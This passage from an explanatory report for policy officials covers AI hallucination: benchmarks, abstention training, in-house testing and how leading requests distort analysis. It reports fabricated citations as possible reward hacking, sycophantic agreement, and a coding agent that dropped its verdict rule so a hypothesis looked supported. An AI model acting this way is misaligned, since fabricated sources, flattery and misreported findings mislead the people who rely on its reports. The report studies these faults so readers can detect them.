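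To show how scoring affects developers' choices, Kalai and colleagues applied a simple safeguard to four leading models of early 2026. Each model answered each SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The safeguard reduced errors but lowered accuracy in all four models, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question included a stated penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the safeguard improved every model's score.

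In the same experiment, the models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly often enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored.

### Testing the explanation on citations

If post-training rewards answers that merely look well supported, fabricated citations should become more common as training proceeds. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested this on three pretrained open-weight models and three later training stages of each, twelve versions in total. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. The 900 questions covered American case law, science and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but rarely cited works, and a third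 had no correct source.

On the questions about rarely cited works, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated or misattributed citation rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Part of this rise is because the models cited more often. One pretrained model gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers, and its finished version did so in 76.3%.

Naboulsi also tested the same models with different requests. Asking for at least two academic citations raised the post-trained models' share of faulty answers from 34.2% to 73.7%. Under Naboulsi's preregistered scoring procedure, the rise was smaller, from 31.7% to 57.2%. Asking for an equally long answer without mentioning sources produced fewer faulty answers, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. Naboulsi then trained a simple grader on the surface features of citations, with no information about whether the works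 existed. It preferred the post-trained models' answers 86% of the time, because they contained more citations.

These results are consistent with the incentive explanation but don't prove it. A model that has learned to follow instructions would also supply citations on request, regardless of how it was rewarded for accuracy. Naboulsi's most specific prediction failed: fabrication did not rise more steeply for rarely cited works, where the incentive to guess should be strongest. The study didn't test any closed or leading models, and one person made all the human judgments used to validate the automated checker. Naboulsi concludes that proof would require changing the reward during training.

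### What the theorem leaves open

The classification bound applies to pretrained models that imitate text well. It sets no minimum error rate for a model that has learned to abstain. OpenAI gives the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums on a calculator and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. The program never hallucinates. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the program's output looks nothing like ordinary text and its δ is therefore large. The proof doesn't support claims that hallucination is mathematically inevitable.

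The theorem doesn't predict the error rate of a research agent either. Search can supply a fact that was missing from the training data, and then the singleton rate no longer limits how accurate the answer can be. If the search fails, right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess. Search also doesn't stop a model from miscounting or miscalculating from the pages it has found.

The theory also handles long reports poorly, because it counts a text with one falsehood as an error just as it does a text with fifty. If a report makes 200 claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being false, it has an 87% chance of containing at least one falsehood. Nearly every long report fails by this measure, so it can't be used to tell good reports from bad ones.

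Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation entirely. They argue that a transformer must always produce another token, so it never chooses whether to answer. Its probabilities, they say, reflect how common a pattern is in text, not whether a statement is true. In their view, better rewards can change a model's style but can't enable it to recognize what it doesn't know, and only an outside check can prevent false answers. They propose one called the Licensing Oracle, which compares each claim with a structured store of facts and blocks those that fail. They report that it made no mistakes in deciding when to abstain.

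The argument about tokens is weak. "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and a model can learn to produce it. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept this but dismiss such an abstention as one more learned pattern. A learned abstention is still useful to someone relying on the answer if the model produces it when it would otherwise be wrong. In their rebuttal, they also treat the OpenAI paper as being only about incentives, although its first half derives errors from pretraining without mentioning rewards. Their case for outside checking is stronger, but the oracle can only confirm facts in its store, and policy reports often need facts that nobody has put in one. Kalai and colleagues don't cite the rebuttal in the Nature paper and have published no known reply.

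### Training models to abstain

Experiments that change a model's training reward can test whether it abstains on the questions it would otherwise get wrong. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), Qwen3-8B at first rarely abstained, even on questions it got wrong. After training with a reward that checked its answers against retrieved documents, it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set about people, places and works, and on 27.5% of those in GPQA, a set of advanced science questions. It would otherwise have answered most of these wrongly. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% relative to its earlier level. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that a transformer has no usable signal of its own uncertainty, though the signal is clearly imperfect.

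Rewarding models for abstaining can leave many questions unanswered. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) used multiple-choice medical questions and varied the reward for abstaining. At the highest reward reported, wrong answers from Qwen-3-4B fell from 32.5% of questions to 10.3%, but the model declined to answer 41.0%. It answered the remaining 49% or so correctly, so about one in six of its answers was wrong. A smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, went from almost never abstaining to abstaining on every question as the reward rose.

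The method failed on open-ended questions because the model initially answered "I don't know" so rarely that training had almost nothing to reinforce. This seriously limits how well the results apply to reports, which consist of open-ended answers.

Several papers from 2026 explain why a sensible scoring rule can still produce a useless model. *KARL* (2026) examined the simplest version, which gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Early in training, many groups of attempts at a question contain only errors and abstentions. The abstentions always score above the group's average, so training favours them before the model has found the right answers. Once every attempt at a question is an abstention, all attempts score the same and learning stops. This doesn't always happen, since *TruthRL* used the same three rewards and kept abstention at a useful level.

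*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this kind of collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. Their rule gives the right behaviour the highest score, but training may get stuck before reaching it. The paper's remedy resembles an earlier method in which the model reports its confidence and loses points according to the squared gap between that confidence and the result.

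For models that search, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining to the difficulty of the question. If the model's estimated chance of success is 80%, an attempt earns 0.8 on average and abstaining earns 0.2. At 30%, the rewards are 0.3 and 0.7. A penalty based on how often the model refuses across a batch of questions keeps it from abstaining too much.

Even when it succeeds, training with a fixed penalty gives a model one fixed level of caution. A penalty of 1, for example, teaches it to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. That threshold is too low for a casualty figure and perhaps too high for a list of ideas. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains one model to follow whatever confidence target it is given, and reports that the model largely keeps its general abilities. The model's behaviour comes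 closest to what Kalai and colleagues asked for.

The experiments support a limited version of the incentive explanation. Changing the reward changes how often models guess, and it can cut errors by two thirds. But the models with published figures here have two to eight billion parameters (adjustable weights), far fewer than the leading systems, and they answered short questions with known answers. We still don't know how well a large model trained this way would abstain from guessing while writing a 40-page assessment.

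### Obscure and specialised subjects

Policy work depends heavily on facts that few documents record, such as one agency's spending on a programme, a district council's vote or the wording of a repealed regulation. Kalai and colleagues mention notes of town meetings as a likely source of singletons, which are facts that appear only once in the training data. Models seldom get national capitals wrong, because these appear in the training data so often. A report on local flood defences may combine rarely and frequently recorded facts in one sentence.

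The remedies also help less on specialised subjects. Search helps only if the agent finds the one page that contains the fact, and few other pages exist to expose a mistake. A model that has learned to abstain will leave the most gaps where it had the least training data, and the missing facts may be the ones the client wanted. An official who then insists on a complete draft again pushes the model to guess.

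Naboulsi found that fabrication rose during post-training for well-known works as well as obscure ones, so a famous author's name in a footnote does not show that the work exists. For facts other than citations, the number of independent documents likely to state them is a better guide to risk than how familiar the subject is. The invented Estonian briefing gives 2004 as the year the country joined the European Union. That date appears in thousands of documents, so a model would probably get it right without the survey. The figure of 18 out of 60 municipalities with a flood plan appears only in the survey, and a model without it could write 23 or 31 just as fluently.

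## Choosing and testing a model for factual work

Models differ in how much they know and how often they guess, so the choice of model affects how many errors a reviewer has to find. Published hallucination rates can mislead buyers making this choice. A buyer will probably read a rate of 4% as four false statements in every hundred, but one prominent leaderboard defines the rate quite differently.

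### What a hallucination rate measures

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, runs a test of factual recall called AA-Omniscience. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Each question has one short, exact answer. The model gets no documents or search tool and is told to answer only if it is confident. A second model grades the reply. For a question on the heating value of coal coke, the correct answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

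The firm calculates three figures from these grades:

> accuracy = correct ÷ all questions
>
> hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)
>
> net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

The hallucination rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, so it excludes every question the model got right.

The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), drops questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than before. Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its maximum effort setting, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The net score is 12 points lower because the model answered about 12 questions in 100 wrongly. Those 12 are 57% of the 21 it failed to answer correctly, and this share is its hallucination rate. Because the published scores are rounded, the true rate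 could be from about 51% to 63%.

So Fable, the model with the best net score, gives a wrong answer more than half the time when it lacks the right one. A user would see a lower error rate of 13%, because Fable gave about 91 answers per 100 questions, leaving aside partially correct ones, and 12 of those were wrong.

Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its accuracy can't be higher than about 66%, because with more right answers it would have one of the three best net scores, and those all belong to Fable at different effort settings. At 65% accuracy, Carbon would fail to answer 35 questions in 100 correctly, and would give wrong answers to about 1.4 of those. At much lower accuracy, it could give nearly 4 wrong answers. Fable therefore answers at least 13 more questions in 100 correctly than Carbon, but gives between three and nine times as many wrong answers.

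A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, and a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would score 0%. The scores below, from the 2025 version of the test, show how misleading the rate can be by itself. Jackson and colleagues published the accuracies and most of the hallucination rates, and the other figures are calculated from those.

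| Model, 2025 test | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Share of its answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31 | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39 | 50% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 39% | 81% | 49 | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22 | 58% |

Haiku had by far the lowest hallucination rate of the four, yet the largest share of its answers was wrong. It abstained on most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, but it could answer so few correctly that its wrong answers still outnumbered its right ones.

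The net score also has a flaw, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 in 2025. Otherwise the measurements look solid. The sampled models' scores barely changed over ten repeated runs. On version 1.1, 86 models did almost equally well on the published and secret questions, so memorising the published set probably doesn't explain their scores.

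### Matching the model to the job

The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer. This penalty corresponds to the 50% confidence threshold in the previous section and is too lenient for much official work.

A buyer can apply a stricter penalty to the same results. If a wrong answer loses three points, Fable's score falls to 79 − 3 × 12 = 43, and Carbon overtakes it if Carbon's accuracy is at least 49%. If a wrong answer loses nine points, which corresponds to 90% confidence, Fable scores −29, and Carbon would be ahead even if it got only 6% of the questions right. Fable might abstain more often if its instructions stated the higher penalty, but in experiments by Kalai and colleagues, leading models abstained far too rarely even when told of a penalty.

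Fable is therefore the better choice when someone will check each answer and missing a fact would have serious consequences. It could suggest which laws may apply to a question, identify an unfamiliar acronym or propose leads for a search. Carbon suits lookups that nobody reviews individually, such as filling in hundreds of cells in a table, because a program can find the empty cells and pass them to a search tool or a member of staff, whereas a wrong figure looks the same as a correct one.

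The best model also depends on the subject. In 2025, models from three different companies led in the six subject areas, so a legal team should look at the scores for law, not only the overall ranking.

A report writer usually works from documents or web pages, which AA-Omniscience doesn't allow. Knowledge still helps a model search, because the model has to recognise terms and choose good queries. But the leaderboard doesn't measure how faithfully a model uses what it finds.

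### Why other tests produce different rankings

Claude did badly in a test of voting information shortly before the American midterm elections of November 2026. The consultancy Dewey Square Group ran the test for a nonprofit, putting real voters' questions to seven chatbots and search assistants. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's coverage, reports that 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate and 5.9% could have misled a voter. Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. In one answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

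This doesn't contradict Fable's first place in recall. Voting rules vary by place and change between elections, so a model that relies on memory can confidently give outdated rules. "Claude" is also a product that runs several models, so the chatbot in the voting test may not have been using Fable. Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings.

When a chatbot can search, its errors have other causes. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a 14-day audit of six commercial chatbots on emerging news. The best was nearly 95% accurate, and most errors came from failing to find the right pages. Accuracy differed between regions of the world and dropped sharply when the question contained a slightly wrong premise. Officials often write such questions because they don't yet understand the subject.

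Language can change the results too. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of figures that Anthropic published in April 2026, includes Claude Mythos Preview's results on questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. Of the model's answers, 12.1% were wrong and 55.2% were "unsure", which leaves about a third correct. On AA-Omniscience the same model got 70.8% right. The questions differ as well as the languages, so language doesn't explain the whole gap, but an organisation that works in Estonian shouldn't rely on an English score.

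For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested whether models' answers stay the same by asking leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff scored the answers on factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions. For the first report, they hand-annotated repeated answers to 22 questions on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

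Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions, but subtler errors recurred. Some chatbots presented outdated figures or policies as current, and several gave the rules of one part of the United Kingdom as though they applied to the whole country. One model failed to produce a coherent answer at all. The study used only 22 questions, so it is better at revealing kinds of error than at ranking models. A test that asks each question only once, however, would miss the day-to-day changes in the answers.

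Summarising tests measure how faithful a model is to a document, not how much it knows. The model summarises the document, and the grader counts claims that the document doesn't support. A model can do well without knowing much, since the document contains everything it needs, and a knowledgeable model may lose points for adding true facts from elsewhere.

HalluHard is closer to the way people work on a draft because it tests models with questions over several turns of conversation, where an early mistake can affect everything that follows. It also checks the citations in the answers.

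Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 tests how well models produce finished professional work. Artificial Analysis built this version with Harvey, a legal software company. It uses 120 private tasks from Harvey that cover 24 areas of legal practice. Three judges grade each piece of work against a list of criteria and check it against the task's source documents. Work that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination gets no credit.

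This rule can create a large gap in usable memos between two models with similar hallucination rates per claim. Suppose a legal memo makes 50 claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being a material hallucination. About 61% of such memos would be free of material hallucinations. If the chance were 2%, only about 36% would be.

| Test | What the model works from | What counts against it | Closest use |
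|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Memory | Wrong answers | Quick factual questions without search |
| Summarising tests | A supplied document | Claims that the document doesn't support | Briefings based on a file |
| HalluHard | A conversation of several turns | Citations that fail a check | Drafts that staff revise with follow-up questions |
| Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 | Source documents for a legal task | Failed criteria; a material hallucination cancels all credit | Finished memos and opinions |
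| Full Fact's benchmark | The same questions every day | Factual errors, stale or inconsistent answers, poor sourcing, imbalance | Public information that changes |

Similar scores don't make models interchangeable either. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, a fact-checking company tested five leading models with similar benchmark scores on 1,000 claims that its users had submitted. At least two of the models gave different verdicts on 63% of the claims. The five-point scale exaggerates the disagreement, since "false" and "mostly false" count as different verdicts. Still, the choice of model would have changed the answer on many claims.

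### The changing figure for GPT-6 Astra

Companies also publish results from private tests, which outsiders can't repeat. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a table of scores that included an "internal hallucination benchmark". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement. The copies from 2:23 to 3:11 that afternoon gave Astra a rate of 4.2% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 12.2%. In a copy from 5:20, after OpenAI had withdrawn and republished the announcement, the rates were 2% and 9.4%. By the following evening, both were back to their original values.

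A spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the model version, the surrounding software and the run. OpenAI had made "fixes" so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the performance available to users. It did not say what it had fixed in the hallucination test, or why it then restored the first figures. Vincent Sunn Chen, an evaluation specialist at another company, said that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and that companies should explain what changed when they revise them.

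Noise of a few percentage points can halve a failure rate of 4.2%, though it hardly matters to a score of 97%. Whether chance could explain the change depends on the size of the test, and two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation doesn't give the number of items. With 200 items, the two rates would mean about eight failures and four, and chance could easily produce that difference. With 5,000 items, they would mean 210 and 100, a difference chance could not plausibly explain.

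The benchmark may not measure factual errors. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists it under alignment, next to tests of whether the model respects restrictions. The announcement also describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities, and the ratio of 12.2% to 4.2% is also about three. If these are the same test, the 4.2% is the rate at which Astra claimed abilities or tools it didn't have, not the rate at which it invents statistics in a report.

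OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a separate test of factual accuracy, based on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. The test measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the one the user reported. Astra makes substantially fewer errors than Sol on both measures. But OpenAI chose these conversations because they tend to produce hallucinations, and it warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. The results can show that one model is better than another, but not how many errors to expect in a briefing.

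### Choosing questions for an in-house test

An organisation can avoid most of these problems by testing models on its own work. Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025) argued that newsrooms should do this because the companies' tests don't measure what matters there. Governments could follow the example of the Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, which generated more than 22,000 question-and-answer pairs from GOV.UK pages and used them to score 11 models on factuality, length and how often they abstained. Its researchers found that smaller models often did about as well as large ones at lower cost, which a buyer looking only at general leaderboards might not expect.

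A department can test models with fewer than 22,000 questions. It can take a random sample of the questions its staff answered over the past year and, before any model sees them, write down the correct answer to each with the passage that supports it. The sample has to be random to estimate the everyday error rate. Staff will also want to add questions that models have answered wrongly before. These are useful for comparing models, but their results belong in a separate count.

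If the test allows web search, the organisation should leave out questions it has already answered in a published report. Otherwise the model may find the report and copy the answer, and the organisation would learn little about how the model handles new work.

Some of the questions should have no answer. In the Open Data Institute test, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, models rarely admitted that they didn't know, and a test made up only of answerable questions would not reveal this. The invented Estonian flood survey from the first section could supply questions of several kinds:

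| Question | Correct response |
|---|---|
| How many of the 60 municipalities have an approved flood plan? | 18 |
| Why do the other 42 have none? | The survey gives no reasons |
| All 60 municipalities have a plan. Which is the oldest? | Only 18 have a plan |
| What did Tamm and Lepik conclude in the *Baltic Journal of Civil Protection*? | There is no trace of such an article |

Leading models still fail on questions like the third. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that in Anthropic's own test of false premises, Mythos Preview responded honestly 80.0% of the time and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 56.7% of the time.

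Another useful test is to ask a few questions that require search while the search tool is switched off. OpenAI does this and counts how often the model fails to say in its final message that search was unavailable. At maximum effort, Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. In an office, this fault would produce a briefing that seems to rest on current sources but doesn't.

### Running and grading the test

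The test should use the product that staff will use, with the same settings, instructions and documents. OpenAI says it ran its evaluations in a research environment or through its API, and the output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's. Each published score is also the highest the model achieved at any effort level, which may not be the level an organisation pays for.

Testers should ask each model every question several times, in a new conversation each time. If a model gets a question wrong in one run out of five on average, a single run has a 20% chance of showing the error, and five runs have a 67% chance of showing it at least once. However, asking 100 questions five times still gives a sample of 100 questions, not 500, because a model's runs on the same question tend to succeed or fail together.

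Graders should not know which model wrote an answer. Someone else can remove the model's name and any distinctive formatting, then mix the answers from all models together. Two people grade each answer separately as correct, partially correct, wrong or abstained, and a third settles their disagreements. Graders should also mark whether an error is material, meaning that it could change a decision, as a wrong legal deadline could but a misspelled name usually would not.

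Graders can use a model to help with large tests, but they need to know how often it is wrong. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes automated judges that the company adjusted until they agreed with a consensus of experts 86% of the time. That is good enough to compare models on news questions, where about 30% of all responses contained an error, but poor for finding rare errors. Suppose 6 answers out of 200 are wrong and the judge misjudges 14% of right and wrong answers alike. It will catch about 5 of the 6 but also reject about 27 of the 194 correct answers. A person then has to read all 32 rejected answers to find the 5 real errors, and will still miss the sixth.

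The organisation should set the penalty for a wrong answer before it sees the results, or staff may pick the penalty that favours the model they already like. In an invented example, two models answer 300 questions, 60 of which have no answer. Correct answers earn one point and abstentions earn nothing.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of 240 answerable questions | 210 | 180 |
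| Wrong, out of 240 answerable questions | 15 | 4 |
| Invented answers to 60 unanswerable questions | 24 | 4 |
| Score on answerable questions, if an error costs 1 point | 195 | 176 |
| Score on all questions, if an error costs 1 point | 171 | 172 |
| Score on all questions, if an error costs 3 points | 93 | 156 |

Model A looks clearly better than Model B on the answerable questions alone. When the unanswerable questions are included, the two are almost level at the lower penalty, and Model B is far ahead at the higher one. The proportion of unanswerable questions affects the result as much as the penalty does, so it should be close to the proportion in real requests. If nobody knows that proportion, the answerable and unanswerable questions need separate scores.

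### How many questions are enough

A model that makes no mistakes on a small test may still make them regularly in use. If a model answers 3% of questions wrong, its chance of getting 100 in a row right is 0.97^100, or about 4.8%. This is just under the conventional 5% cutoff, so statisticians say that zero errors in 100 answers is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate of up to about 3%. For any test without errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions.

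The limit rises as soon as errors appear:

| Errors found | Highest plausible rate, 100 questions | 300 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 6.2% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 10.2% | 3.5% | 1.0% |

An organisation that can tolerate no more than 1% wrong answers needs to test a model on about 300 questions, and the model must get every one right. This holds only if the questions are a random sample of the work and independent of one another. Twenty questions about the same regulation provide closer to one question's worth of evidence than twenty, because a model that misunderstands the regulation may fail them all.

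Comparing two models takes more questions than most people expect. If one model gets 10% wrong and the other 5%, a test that gives each model different questions needs about 430 per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces this number. The grader can then look only at the questions that exactly one model got wrong. If Model A failed 10 of these and Model B failed 2, equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. If the split were 7 to 5, there would be no reason to prefer either model, and the buyer could choose on price.

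### Retesting after a change

A test result applies to one version of a model with one set of instructions and tools. The organisation should record all of these with the date, and repeat the full test when any of them changes. Suppliers sometimes update a product without changing its name, so a short regular check is also useful. Fifty questions a week would reveal a serious fault. A model that normally gets 5% wrong would average two or three mistakes, and would make eight or more by chance less than once in a hundred weeks. Four or five mistakes could easily occur by chance, so a check of this size can't reliably detect a small decline.

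Test questions also go out of date. An answer key written in January may be wrong by June if a benefit rate or a deadline has changed, and the grader would mark an up-to-date model as mistaken. Someone has to check the key against the current rules before each full test. Questions that every model gets right no longer help to tell the models apart, so staff can replace them with new ones from recent work. They should keep enough old questions to compare the new version with the last.

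Regular testing is little use if the organisation can't act on the results. Elena Simperl of the Open Data Institute, quoted by Computer Weekly, advises governments against long contracts with whichever supplier is temporarily ahead on price or benchmarks. A contract could require notice of model changes and let the buyer keep the old version until the new one passes the test.

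## Asking for analysis and reporting uncertainty

An official who commissions an analysis controls the wording of the request, but can't change how the model was trained. In the request, the official may reveal which answer they hope for, or ask for evidence that may not exist. The official also decides whether to ask the model how sure it is, and how much weight to give its reply.

### Agreement with the user

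Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the view its user appears to hold, even when that makes its answer less accurate. One cause is post-training, which rewards the answers people prefer. According to *PARROT* (2025), Sharma and colleagues analysed about 15,000 comparisons between answers and estimated that an answer was about 6% more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's beliefs.

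In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute measured how much a prompt's wording affects flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults in models' answers. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable subjects, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They had a model turn each question into statements, beliefs and convictions with the same content, which gave 440 prompts. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered them, and two models graded the answers for these faults.

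Answers to plain questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, 24 percentage points lower than answers to the other versions. The score also rose with the user's certainty, from a bare statement to "I believe" to "I am convinced".

Part of this gap exists because a plain question contains no view to agree with. Dubois and colleagues also tested remedies, and those results are better evidence. In one remedy, the model rewrote the user's statement as a question and then answered it in the same conversation. This reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic, even though the model had seen the user's view. Sycophancy fell further when the answering model received only the rewritten question.

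A question mark isn't enough if the view stays in the request. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, put 20 personal decisions to 106 models, such as what to name a cat, and asked about both options so that a model's own preference cancelled out. Putting "I've settled on Luna" before "Is it the better choice?" raised agreement by 24 points on average, and raised it in 105 of the 106 models. (The match with the earlier 24 is a coincidence, as the scales differ.)

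Parikh concludes that newer models react to the construction of the user's sentence. When the user wrote "Luna is the better choice, right?", Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed 39 points less often than when asked neutrally, while the much older Claude 3 Haiku agreed 7 points more often. But every model that clearly resisted "right?" agreed at least as often as usual when the user stated the same preference without it. Of the 106 models, 103 also agreed more often with "maybe?" than with "right?". An organisation that tests for sycophancy with one fixed phrase could therefore approve a model that is still sycophantic when the hint is worded differently.

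Both experiments used questions without a right answer, so they measured agreement rather than error. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study of wrong beliefs, in which a simple statement of opinion led models from seven families to agree with the user 63.7% of the time on average.

### Arguing for a set conclusion

An official may even ask a model to argue for a decision that the minister has already made. No published experiment appears to compare how many fabrications models produce when they write reports on the same policy question with and without a required conclusion. The closest evidence comes from studies of political persuasion.

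In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models talk to almost 77,000 British adults about 707 political issues, with instructions to persuade each person of a set position. An automated checker, whose ratings correlated well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims.

When the instructions also told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. GPT-4o also made more claims, over 25 per conversation compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. At those rates, a conversation with GPT-4o would contain nine or more inaccurate claims, up from about two at most.

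Every model had a side to argue, so this experiment isolates the effect of demanding facts to support a set conclusion, not the effect of the set conclusion itself. Also, an inaccurate claim isn't necessarily invented, and the models were chatting rather than writing reports. Still, the result fits Naboulsi's finding that asking for at least two citations sharply increased the share of answers with a faulty citation.

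Asking for a particular conclusion can also distort a report in which every number is sound. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave two agents, Claude Code and Codex, survey data from many countries and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times. When the prompt gave the agents anti-immigration views, they chose different methods, but their estimates and verdicts did not shift overall. An explicit instruction to look for supporting results raised the share of Claude Code's reports that declared the hypothesis supported from 10% to 90%, while its estimates stayed essentially the same.

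Claude Code did this by leaving out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and statistically significant. A reviewer who checked only the numbers would have found nothing wrong. The person commissioning an analysis can guard against this by writing down, before any results arrive, what would count as support for each conclusion.

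### Rewriting a leading request

In the invented Estonian case, the official might have written:

> We are convinced that municipalities have no flood plans because they lack money. Write a two-page briefing that makes this case, with at least five academic sources.

A neutral version would be:

> In the attached survey, 18 of 60 Estonian municipalities have an approved flood plan. Why might the other 42 have none? If anything in this question is wrong, say so first. Set out the plausible rival explanations. For each one, search separately for evidence for and against it, quote the passage behind each claim, and say what finding would rule it out. Mark anything you infer that no source states. List what you looked for and could not find. If the evidence does not favour any explanation, say so. There is no minimum number of sources.

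The new request leaves out both the official's conviction and the demand for a case. It doesn't mention money, because even a tentative hint may lead the model to agree. If money matters, a competent search should find it, and the official can ask about it afterwards in a separate conversation.

The last paragraph tells the model that it may return without an answer. Naboulsi tested a similar instruction, which told models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. Models given this instruction cited something in 31.9% of their answers, compared with 67.7% when they were given only the question. Some of the lost citations may have been real, so a reader should expect the report to contain less material as well as fewer wrong citations.

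Asking for rival explanations doesn't ensure that the model weighs them fairly. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent, running on DeepSeek-v4-pro, that tested a hypothesis on synthetic data and declared it refuted because no model exceeded 85% accuracy. In its discussion, the agent raised the right objection, that its synthetic data might be harder than real data, but dismissed it with three irrelevant arguments. An earlier, easier version of the data had produced 100% accuracy, which was strong evidence for the objection. This single case gives no failure rate, but it shows why a section headed "Alternative explanations" is little evidence that the agent weighed them fairly, and why the reviewer has to check what evidence the agent used to reject each one.

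The agent is instructed to search separately because its first results can influence the rest of its search. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an early supporting document can lead an agent to write similar queries, open more supporting results and stop before it finds any counterevidence. The report's conclusion may then be one-sided even if every citation is correct.

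Xiao and colleagues measured this on 200 questions from medical systematic reviews. Each study had a score from −1 to 1 for the direction of its evidence, and two models searched the same set of studies in different orders. The average score of the studies the models read changed by about 0.24 depending on whether supporting or opposing studies came first. Xiao and colleagues propose a statistical correction, but it needs a known set of documents and a record of the probability that the agent would pick each one. A department using a commercial product will seldom have either, but it can at least ask for the list of queries and check whether the agent looked for evidence on more than one side.

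Nobody appears to have tested the whole rewritten request on policy briefings. There is good evidence for removing the user's view and reasonable evidence for permitting gaps, but the instructions on rival explanations and separate searches are based mainly on known failures that they might prevent.

### How far to trust stated confidence

An official can also ask the model to attach a probability to each claim. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such probabilities are informative. Each of 15 models answered 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions three times, giving a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, words at particular places in well-known books, and facts unavailable to the model, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

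The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A claim made at 90% has a squared gap of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. Someone who guessed among four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875 on average.

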